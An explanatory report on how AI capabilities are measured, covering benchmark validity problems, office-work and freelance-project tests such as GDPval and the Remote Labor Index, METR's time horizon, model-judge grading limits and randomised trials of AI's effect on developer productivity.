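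- **Statistics.** Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models.
- **Justification.** Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Easily available test questions can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. For example, students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't show how well it would handle large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

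The review makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability, and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by checking whether a strict answer format lowers scores.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, by keeping some tasks secret and testing for leaks.
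6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Explain why the test is a valid measure.

Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They approve of its clear definition, original questions and repeated runs, but note that its makers kept no questions secret and did not analyse models' mistakes. Models scored significantly lower on similar new problems written by other researchers, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics, but that people should be more careful when using it to make claims about "logical reasoning".

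The percentages describe what the papers reported, and a paper can argue well for a bad test or fail to explain why a good one works. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that a second reviewer checked. The review excludes tests that companies released without a conference paper, and it can't show whether the private evals of large laboratories are any better.

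### Exams made for people

Benchmarks often reuse questions from human exams. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared its results on the SAT, the GRE and other exams with those of human candidates, and many people took the results as a sign of general intelligence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, comparing it to reading a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean it was dead.

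Psychologists develop a test by trying it on a sample of the people it is for and checking that the answers really depend on the trait they want to measure. A simple model of this is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, αᵢ is a starting level and εᵢ is noise. A test has measurement invariance if the relationship between trait and answers is the same in every group. Without it, equal scores in two groups don't imply equal amounts of the trait. Take an exam question that asks for an obscure legal rule. Among people, those who know the rule have usually studied law for years and can also advise a client, so λᵢ is high. A language model may know the rule only because it has read the textbook, in which case its answer is much weaker evidence of legal skill.

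Personality tests are an extreme example. People's average scores on a common test fall between about 2.9 and 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some questions are reversed, so that agreeing lowers the score. A model that answered 5 to every question would get 5 on the ordinary questions and 1 on the reversed ones. Its average would be about 3, so it would appear to have a typical human personality.

Sühr and colleagues argue that agreement with existing tests is not enough to show that a new test measures intelligence. Models trained with more computing power tend to do better on most tests, so the tests may agree because they all reflect computing power.

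The objection is strong against claims about human traits but much weaker against the modest claim that a model can answer exam questions, which may be all a student looking for a tutor wants to know. Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks can reliably rank models and have driven progress in machine learning. But they limit this to models trained on the same data, a condition competing language models rarely meet.

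### Easy for people, hard for models

An exam may measure different things in people and models, since the two don't always find the same questions hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), models tended to do worse on the kinds of task that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of task. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The researchers had written all the questions to make models fail, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

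The researchers got the idea from social media posts about advanced models making silly mistakes. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. To qualify, a question had to be simple, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers then wrote variations on each question and gave the original to four people, who could use only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They dropped ambiguous questions and any that fewer than three of the four people got right. This left 136 families of four similar questions, 544 in total.

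Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four from c. One wrong answer in six lowers this chance from 100% to 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the family's score.

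| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 86% on the stricter score. Some drop is inevitable. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread evenly and at random, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

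A business that wants to automate a simple task it performs thousands of times a day needs the stricter figure. But the study doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, and every model in the table except Flash-Lite did better than that on the full set. Nobody asked the same people to answer repeatedly, but if they had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, they would answer four in a row correctly only about 68% of the time.

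### What a point is worth

Claude Opus 5.5 is either 6.6 or 29.4 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the same answers, depending on the scoring rule. The size of a gap also depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers include. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a plain average over all questions, a ten-point gain in law raises the total by about 1.3 points and the same gain in chemistry raises it by 0.2, although there is no reason to think that law is a six times better sign of general ability.

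The mix of easy and hard tasks is just as arbitrary. Suppose a company releases seven models, each of which masters one more level of difficulty than the last and solves every task up to that level. Two tests cover the same seven levels but have different numbers of tasks at each:

| Model | Score on test X | Score on test Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 45% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
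| 5 | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

Each model was one level better than the last, but neither test shows steady progress. On test X, progress appears to almost stop before a breakthrough with the fifth model, while on test Y it appears to slow down from the fourth model onwards. Equal gains in score can reflect different amounts of improvement: on test X, it took three releases to get from 40% to 50%, but only one to get from 80% to 90%. This is sometimes called the Y-axis problem, because it makes the vertical axis of a graph of scores over time hard to interpret.

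The later gain is bigger by other measures. Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of failures, while going from 40% to 50% cuts it by a sixth. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with α set to 1, the later gain requires twice as large an increase in capability (0.81 against 0.41). The right unit depends on the purpose. For example, someone who has to repair every mistake by hand should probably count failures.

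Both tests put the seven models in the same order, so the problem matters little to a laboratory that only wants to know which of two checkpoints is better on one eval. It matters more when the laboratory weighs a gain on one eval against a loss on another. The invented laboratory described earlier rejects any change that lowers another score by more than one point. A one-point drop means 50% more failures if the model scores 98% on an eval, but only 2% more if it scores 50%. The laboratory could instead limit how much the number of failures may grow, but someone would still have to decide how serious each kind of failure is.

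### The pull towards tasks that a program can check

Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer. Adamczewski of Epoch AI explains that human grading used to be far too expensive for tests with a thousand or so items. Benchmark makers therefore preferred tasks with clear right answers. These tasks are also convenient for training, because a program can reward the model automatically. If laboratories train and test models on the same kind of task, the models' scores will probably rise faster than their ability to do work that is harder to grade.

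Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see this problem in attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research. Most such tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on them. But they believe there is a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones.

Their evidence includes what Kapoor's team calls a shadow evaluation. The team gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference. One was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from Nature, the agent handled the engineering well and ran hundreds of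 experiments. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and left much of its time and computing power unused. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Some experts thought better software around the model would have fixed part of the problem. Newer models may do better, and Kapoor's group plans to repeat its tests regularly.

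Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report similarly weak results from a different test. They asked models to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This doesn't quite fit the argument about checking, because a program can measure how much a training method improves a model. The difficulty seems to have been coming up with the idea.

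OpenAI's own figures are more favourable. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the company's claim that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Performance varies widely even within technical work. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models.

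Mathematics fits the argument better. Kelly and colleagues list formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among AI's recent successes. A computer can check a proof even if the proof was extremely hard to find. Overall, there is good evidence that scores on checkable tasks are a poor guide to how well AI does open-ended research, but the difficulty of checking is probably only part of the reason.

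### A disagreement at Epoch AI

Adamczewski and Burnham disagree about how much to blame benchmarks for such gaps. Adamczewski says on the Epoch AI podcast that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could solve questions like those in GPQA to affect the economy much more than it had by the time models scored about 50%. He admits that he was naive, but he also sees a pattern in which people design a test to capture some broad ability, models do very well on it, and the practical benefits turn out smaller than expected. He suspects that long, messy real-world tasks are inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

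Burnham replies that GPQA worked as intended. Models that score well on it can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, but it was never going to show how much this would help a working scientist. He thinks people have always expected too much from benchmarks, and that today's are far better than those of 2019, when it was unclear whether they correlated with anything. In his view, benchmarks should use tasks that matter in themselves, so that nobody has to generalise far beyond them. An unsolved mathematics problem is one example, because some mathematician wants the solution.

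Adamczewski agrees that a model that passes a test can do very similar tasks, but asks what counts as "very similar". In practice people want to generalise further, and nobody can say exactly how far is safe. OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of office tasks, as an early sign of automation, but he says productivity statistics don't seem to have followed its scores.

They also disagree about whether the effects were small. Burnham points to the enormous investment in AI and its growing revenue, and argues that even models without strong reasoning would have changed the economy once people had learned how to use them. Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's capabilities. If so, a model could have the ability a test was meant to measure and still have little effect on the economy for years, so economic statistics are weak evidence against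 a test.

Burnham is right that the mistake lies in the conclusions people draw from GPQA rather than in GPQA itself. But in Adamczewski's experience, people mostly overestimate the practical effects, whereas simple carelessness would lead them to underestimate about as often. Anyone who predicts economic effects from a new benchmark should therefore lower their first guess.

### A poor measure can be a good guide

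A laboratory that uses a test to direct research can tolerate a good deal of mismatch between the test and the ability it claims to measure, as long as changes that raise the score usually improve the ability too. ImageNet was an odd measure of vision because it included many breeds of dog and gave each photograph only one label, although about 20% of the photographs could reasonably have had several. Freiesleben and Zezulka still find its rankings good enough to track engineering progress.

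Whether a benchmark is a good guide depends on the changes that researchers try. Suppose a laboratory wants a model that is more useful to scientists and measures progress with GPQA. One team adds better scientific texts to the pretraining data, which raises the score by three points and also helps the model plan experiments. Another trains the model on more four-option questions, which raises the score by four points and has no other effect. GPQA is a good guide if all the teams work like the first, but it is a bad guide for choosing between these two changes because the less useful one scores higher.

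The laboratory can check this by asking scientists to compare the old and new models on their own research problems, without telling them which is which. If the scientists prefer the new model for 10 of 12 changes that raised the GPQA score, GPQA is probably a useful guide, since chance alone would produce a result at least that good only about 2% of the time. If they prefer it for seven, the result could easily be luck.

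The mistakes that models make on a test can also guide research. Scores on Humanity's First Exam are a poor estimate of how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models got wrong. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more thinking time raised its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. A team that wants to prevent these failures should therefore work on how the model reads images before trying to make it think longer.

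## Tests built from real work and long projects

A score is easier to interpret when the test consists of work that people already pay for, or of projects that would take a skilled person days. Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks they reviewed, but several newer tests come much closer to real work. These tests also cost far more to run and grade than exam questions. A laboratory therefore has to consider both what such a test measures and whether its results arrive soon enough to influence training.

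### GDPval: office work judged by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From these it chose 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, such as software developers and editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced in their jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. An average task takes an expert about seven hours.

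OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and compared models on those. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the professional's. The experts could sometimes guess which model had produced the work, and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. It did best on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Fortune (2025). On Epoch AI's podcast in 2026, Greg Burnham called the test close to saturated. Patwardhan and colleagues had hoped it would have no ceiling, because OpenAI can replace the professional's work with a stronger model's and continue comparing.

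OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gave no GDPval score, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called odd. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model on its own adaptation of GDPval and rated it about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If the ratings work like LMArena's, judges would prefer Astra's work over Sol's about 44% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task, not because it is less capable.

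A high win rate doesn't translate directly into time saved. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, but somebody still has to check the result. Suppose a professional reads the model's version and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)·H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time to check its work, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the chance that the model's version is good enough. The study's averages were 109 minutes for R and 404 for H, and GPT-5 had a w of 39%. With about 4.5 minutes for M, the total is 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. With the same times and a w of 71%, the figure would be 1.75. This leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the professional misses. When GPT-5 lost a comparison, experts judged its work unusable in roughly 29% of cases,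 and harmful or dangerously wrong in about 3%.

The score also depends partly on presentation. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A longer prompt that made the model inspect its pages removed them. Together with other fixes, this prompt raised the win rate by five points without any change to the model.

GDPval's main weakness is that every task is self-contained. The model is told what to do and given the files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the problem is and who has the information. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or using a company's own software.

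### What GDPval's name promises

Tejal Patwardhan told Axios that OpenAI could finally measure how its models perform "in the real world" (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). The GDPval study argues that a test of ability can show a technology's economic relevance before figures on adoption and growth do. Tom Adamczewski, as described earlier, thinks GDPval failed as an early sign of automation.

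Burnham answers that OpenAI "fell prey to a pun in the name". He thinks GDPval meets its core goal of showing that models can do self-contained digital tasks, which he separates from the stretch goal of predicting automation. He borrows a comparison from Florian Brand, who worked on Epoch AI's report on GDPval and likened the test's tasks to bug fixes in programming. AI now does many of those fixes, and programmers spend much more of their day delegating and reviewing, but the profession still exists.

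OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) finds that larger gains on GDPval go with faster growth in businesses' use of its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 types of department. That accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 of them, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time. So the evidence that GDPval predicts even the use of OpenAI's own products is weak.

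Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by share of GDP at all, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models are worth their price. Their rival test covers 11 such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12%. This choice of fields suits someone who wants to follow the strongest models, or a company deciding which customers to pursue, but a government that wants to know how AI will affect ordinary office workers needs something closer to GDPval.

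GDPval with human graders is far too slow for daily training decisions. OpenAI had each model attempt each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes just over an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, or a year's work for one person. A laboratory can do that for a major release but not for each of the 1,000 checkpoints that a project like Tülu 3 produces.

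### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and collected 550 projects. After review and additions from other sources, the final version has 240. Half of these took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to deliver the finished work.

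The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one project involving an engagement ring. The client wants a 3D model of the ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the score is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. These were often inadequate, especially for design work, because a product could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

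In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Most were cheap, and together they were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Many failures were basic. Across the agents, about 18% of deliveries had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so neither the improvement nor Fable's lead is likely to be due to chance.

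The 41% figure applies to projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, not to all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork, physical work, work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs whose success only shows later, such as improving a website's search ranking.

Grading may also have become less reliable. In the first study, evaluators agreed on 94.4% of pass-or-fail judgements, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. If they each passed 41% at random, they would agree only 52% of the time, so evaluators now have to tell good work from bad to agree about 94% of the time. Burnham recalls hearing of an agent that was asked to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob. Such failures are easy to reject, but he expects finer judgements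 to be harder, as do Mazeika and colleagues.

The index has a second score, which was more useful when nearly every project failed. Evaluators compare two agents' attempts and choose the one closer to what a client would accept, and a rating system like LMArena's turns these choices into points. Manus got 509 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The number of projects the two agents passed differed by only four. A laboratory can use such comparisons to tell whether a new version of its model is closer to producing acceptable work, even if the model still fails every project.

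Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average for a pass-or-fail judgement, so three judgements on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours, or one working day for twenty people. Grading is much faster than in GDPval, mainly because the evaluators answer a coarser question. A laboratory could run the test on each serious candidate for release, but not on every change a team proposes.

### METR's time horizon

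The percentages on both tests depend on how many easy and hard tasks their makers included, which is the Y-axis problem again. METR reports a length of time instead. Its method, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has four steps:

1. Collect tasks that range from very short to many hours, and record how long skilled people take to complete each one.
2. Have the model attempt every task, usually several times.
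3. Fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

This length is the model's 50% time horizon. The curve is logistic, meaning that it is S-shaped:

P(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a horizon of four hours may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

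In this invented example, a test has 20 tasks of each of four lengths, and an older and a newer model attempt each task once:

| Time a skilled person needs | Older model solves | Newer model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 16 | 20 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 19 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 16 |

A curve with β = 0.69 and h = 4 hours fits the older model well, predicting success rates of 94%, 80%, 50% and 20%. Its 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who can't check the work.

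The newer model solves most tasks of every length, so the tasks are too short to show where its success rate falls to 50%. A curve of the same steepness crosses 50% at about 72 hours, more than four times the length of the longest tasks. If the model had solved two fewer of the 16-hour tasks, the estimate would be 48 hours, and if it had solved two more, 130 hours. Luck usually changes such a result by about two tasks out of 20.

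METR's own estimates show the same problem. The 2025 paper used about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% range ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model had solved too many of the long tasks. By August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described the measure as saturated. Without longer tasks, any precise figure for the stronger models of late 2026 would be mostly extrapolation.

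Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. If METR had three people complete each of 20 month-long (160-hour) tasks, it would have to pay for 9,600 hours of skilled work. The horizon also depends on the model's token budget, as the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity estimates showed.

It's easy to read too much into a time horizon because it is given in hours. METR's tasks are mostly well specified and a program can usually score them, so a horizon of 14 hours doesn't mean that a model can take over any two days of an engineer's job. But a time horizon is much better than a percentage score for following progress over several years, as long as the test includes tasks that models fail.

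A time horizon adds little when a laboratory compares two of its own checkpoints, because it is calculated from the same passes and failures as an ordinary score, and the laboratory can compare those directly, task by task. The laboratory also has to wait while the models work through the longest tasks, so time horizons are better suited to occasional reports on overall progress.

### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program

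MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, uses a program's size as a rough guide to difficulty, which avoids the cost of timing people. The model has to rebuild an existing command-line program using its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. It can give this copy any input and look at the output, for instance to find the exact wording of an error message. A grading program then checks whether the new version behaves like the original.

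The originals range from small utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines, such as Pkl, a programming language from Apple. Adamczewski, who led the work, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the approach could extend to programs of tens of millions of lines. At the time of recording, the largest task that models had definitely completed was a converter for Markdown, a simple format for web text. The original converter has about 16,000 lines. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks for this task, but stressed that nobody had measured it. The best models had not finished the hardest tasks within a budget of up to about a billion tokens, though he thought they probably would with more.

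Many of the original programs are public, so a model may have seen their code in training. But Epoch AI found in August that models do nearly as well when they have to write in rarely used programming languages, for which training data contains little code to copy. This suggests that they don't simply recite code they have seen.

The original program makes grading easy, but it also fully specifies what the new program should do, and the model can keep comparing the two until they match. Software engineers rarely have such a complete specification, since customers change their minds and requirements conflict. MirrorCode therefore tests whether a model can build something large when the goal is exact, but not whether it can decide what to build.

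Automatic grading costs almost nothing, but running the test can be expensive. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, a billion input tokens cost $8,000, before any discount for repeated text and not counting output tokens, which cost more. A laboratory can't spend that on each proposed change. But it could use the smaller programs in daily work, choosing a size at which its current model succeeds about half the time. It could then give a small experimental model and the final large one the same kind of test at different levels of difficulty.

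### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that nobody has solved, despite attempts, but for which a program can check a proposed solution. Factoring a very large number is similar, because finding the factors may be extremely hard but anyone can check them by multiplying. The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes its checking program, and Burnham reviews all the problems.

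Each solution is worth having in itself and, as with the Erdős problems, no answer can have leaked. Epoch AI also hopes to learn whether models have new ideas, so it chooses problems that may well require something people would recognise as a new idea. This makes each solution worth reading for its method.

Requiring answers that a program can check excludes a lot of mathematics, including most questions that need a long proof in ordinary language. Epoch AI also accepts that the test may not produce a simple accuracy score, and suggests treating each problem as a case study. Like the Erdős problems, these problems are too hard to guide daily training but useful for testing each new generation of models.

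### Three ways to grade

Adamczewski sorts benchmarks by who does the grading: a program, a language model or a person. Burnham finds the two extremes promising and is less sure about the "tempting" middle. The tests above, together with one that uses a model judge, give some idea of the costs:

| Grader | Example | Time per judgement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | MirrorCode | Little or no human time | Works only if the task has an exact goal |
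| Model judge with a rubric | APEX-Agents | Little human time once the rubric exists | Can make the same mistake every time |
| Trained evaluator | Remote Labor Index | 11 minutes on average | Answers a coarse question |
| Expert in the occupation | GDPval | More than an hour | Experts often disagree |

A grading program always gives the same result for the same work, but that result may be wrong, as it often was on SWE-bench Pro. MirrorCode largely avoids this problem because the original program defines what is correct.

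APEX-Agents, from the training-data company Mercor, covers investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Experts write a rubric, or list of specific criteria, for each task, and a language model checks the answer against it. In a case about leaked customer data, an answer might lose a point if it doesn't say whether the company broke a particular clause of a contract. Burnham believes a model can judge criteria this narrow. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 73.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, each with a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so these scores don't show which is better.

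Graders using a rubric can credit only what its writer thought of. The Remote Labor Index's trial of checklists suggests that this limitation matters more in design than in law, where an answer about a clause is either right or wrong.

To measure how well a model can judge whole products without a rubric for each task, OpenAI trained a grader to imitate GDPval's experts. Agreement counts as 1 if both graders give the same verdict, 0 if they prefer opposite products, and one half if only one of them calls a tie. The automatic grader's average agreement with a human expert was 66%, compared with 71% between two human experts. This gap is larger than it looks, because two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree half the time. The automatic grader had about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

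The kind of grading error matters as much as the number of errors. If experts disagree because of personal taste, averaging several experts' grades brings the score closer to the overall view of the profession. A model judge that favours a certain style will favour it in every comparison, so adding comparisons won't remove the bias. OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader agreed less well with experts when it judged capable OpenAI models, and the study links this to evidence that models favour their own answers. If a laboratory used such a judge every day, its teams would soon learn which kinds of answers it scores higher.

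Human grading is cheaper where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, the official judges marked Google's AI solutions in the same way as the pupils' solutions. Two judges mark each solution, using detailed rubrics that they revise as new cases come up. Burnham suggests also submitting AI work to short-story prizes and academic conferences, with AI companies paying for the extra reviewing. These events typically happen once a year, so a laboratory could use them to check a finished model but not to guide its training.

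### How much a model judge can save

A laboratory can combine the two kinds of judge by having a model grade every answer and people grade a random sample, then using the differences in the sample to correct the model's average. If the model passes 70% of all answers, but its pass rate on the sample is five percentage points higher than the human graders' rate, the corrected score is 65%. This removes the model's bias, but the laboratory still has to work out how many human grades it needs.

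Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit for answers that are simply right or wrong. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it judges, no correction method of this kind can save more than half of the human grades. With the best correction and unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the share of human grades still needed is

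1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. Its judge rejects every incorrect answer but also a quarter of the correct ones, so the judge is also right 80% of the time. In this case ρ² is 0.375, so a laboratory that would have needed 1,000 human grades needs 625. No other judge with the same accuracy would reduce that number further. As the accuracy of both model and judge approaches 100%, the number falls towards 500 but never below it.

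The limit applies most directly to a laboratory's newest model, because there may be no better model to judge it. Most daily experiments use much smaller models, which a strong model can judge. If a small model gets half its answers right and the judge is correct 95% of the time, and is as likely to pass a wrong answer as to fail a right one, ρ² is 0.81 and the laboratory needs 190 human grades instead of 1,000. Judges are probably accurate enough for this when answers are short and checkable. For work like GDPval's, where even experts agree only 71% of the time, a laboratory would first have to decide whose grades to treat as correct.

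## Measuring what AI does in actual use

Even a test built from paid work has a fixed set of tasks, and somebody has to grade the results. Researchers can avoid both constraints by studying people who use AI in their own jobs. They can run a randomised trial, analyse records from a product already in use, or wait for users' opinions after a release. This evidence is closer to what a laboratory wants to know, but it usually takes much longer to get than a benchmark score.

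### Randomised trials

People who choose to use AI may differ in skill or kind of work from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show what difference AI made. A randomised trial assigns AI to people or tasks by chance, so if the trial is large enough, a clear difference in time or quality between those with AI and those without is probably due to the AI.

Early trials gave every participant the same small task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, were 56% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of code in the model's training data. Other researchers had studied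 real jobs but measured output by counting lines of code or finished code changes. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for example by writing longer code to do the same thing.

Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, designed their own trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. For each task, the trial went as follows:

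1. The developer chose a real piece of work, such as a bug to fix, and forecast how long it would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, submitted it for the project's normal review, and reported the time spent.

The developers defined the 246 tasks before the coin toss, so AI could not change what counted as a task. When the coin allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was

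S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, so a task that took two hours without it took about 2 hours 23 minutes. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Machine learning experts had predicted a saving of 38%, and economics experts 39%.

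This result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to experts working on code they knew well. It is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. But the developers' mistake matters for any method that relies on people's own impressions, because they had just spent weeks or months working both with and without AI and were still wrong about whether it had made them faster.

### When developers won't work without AI

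METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. In the raw results (METR, 2026), AI shortened those ten developers' tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. It shortened the new recruits' tasks by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

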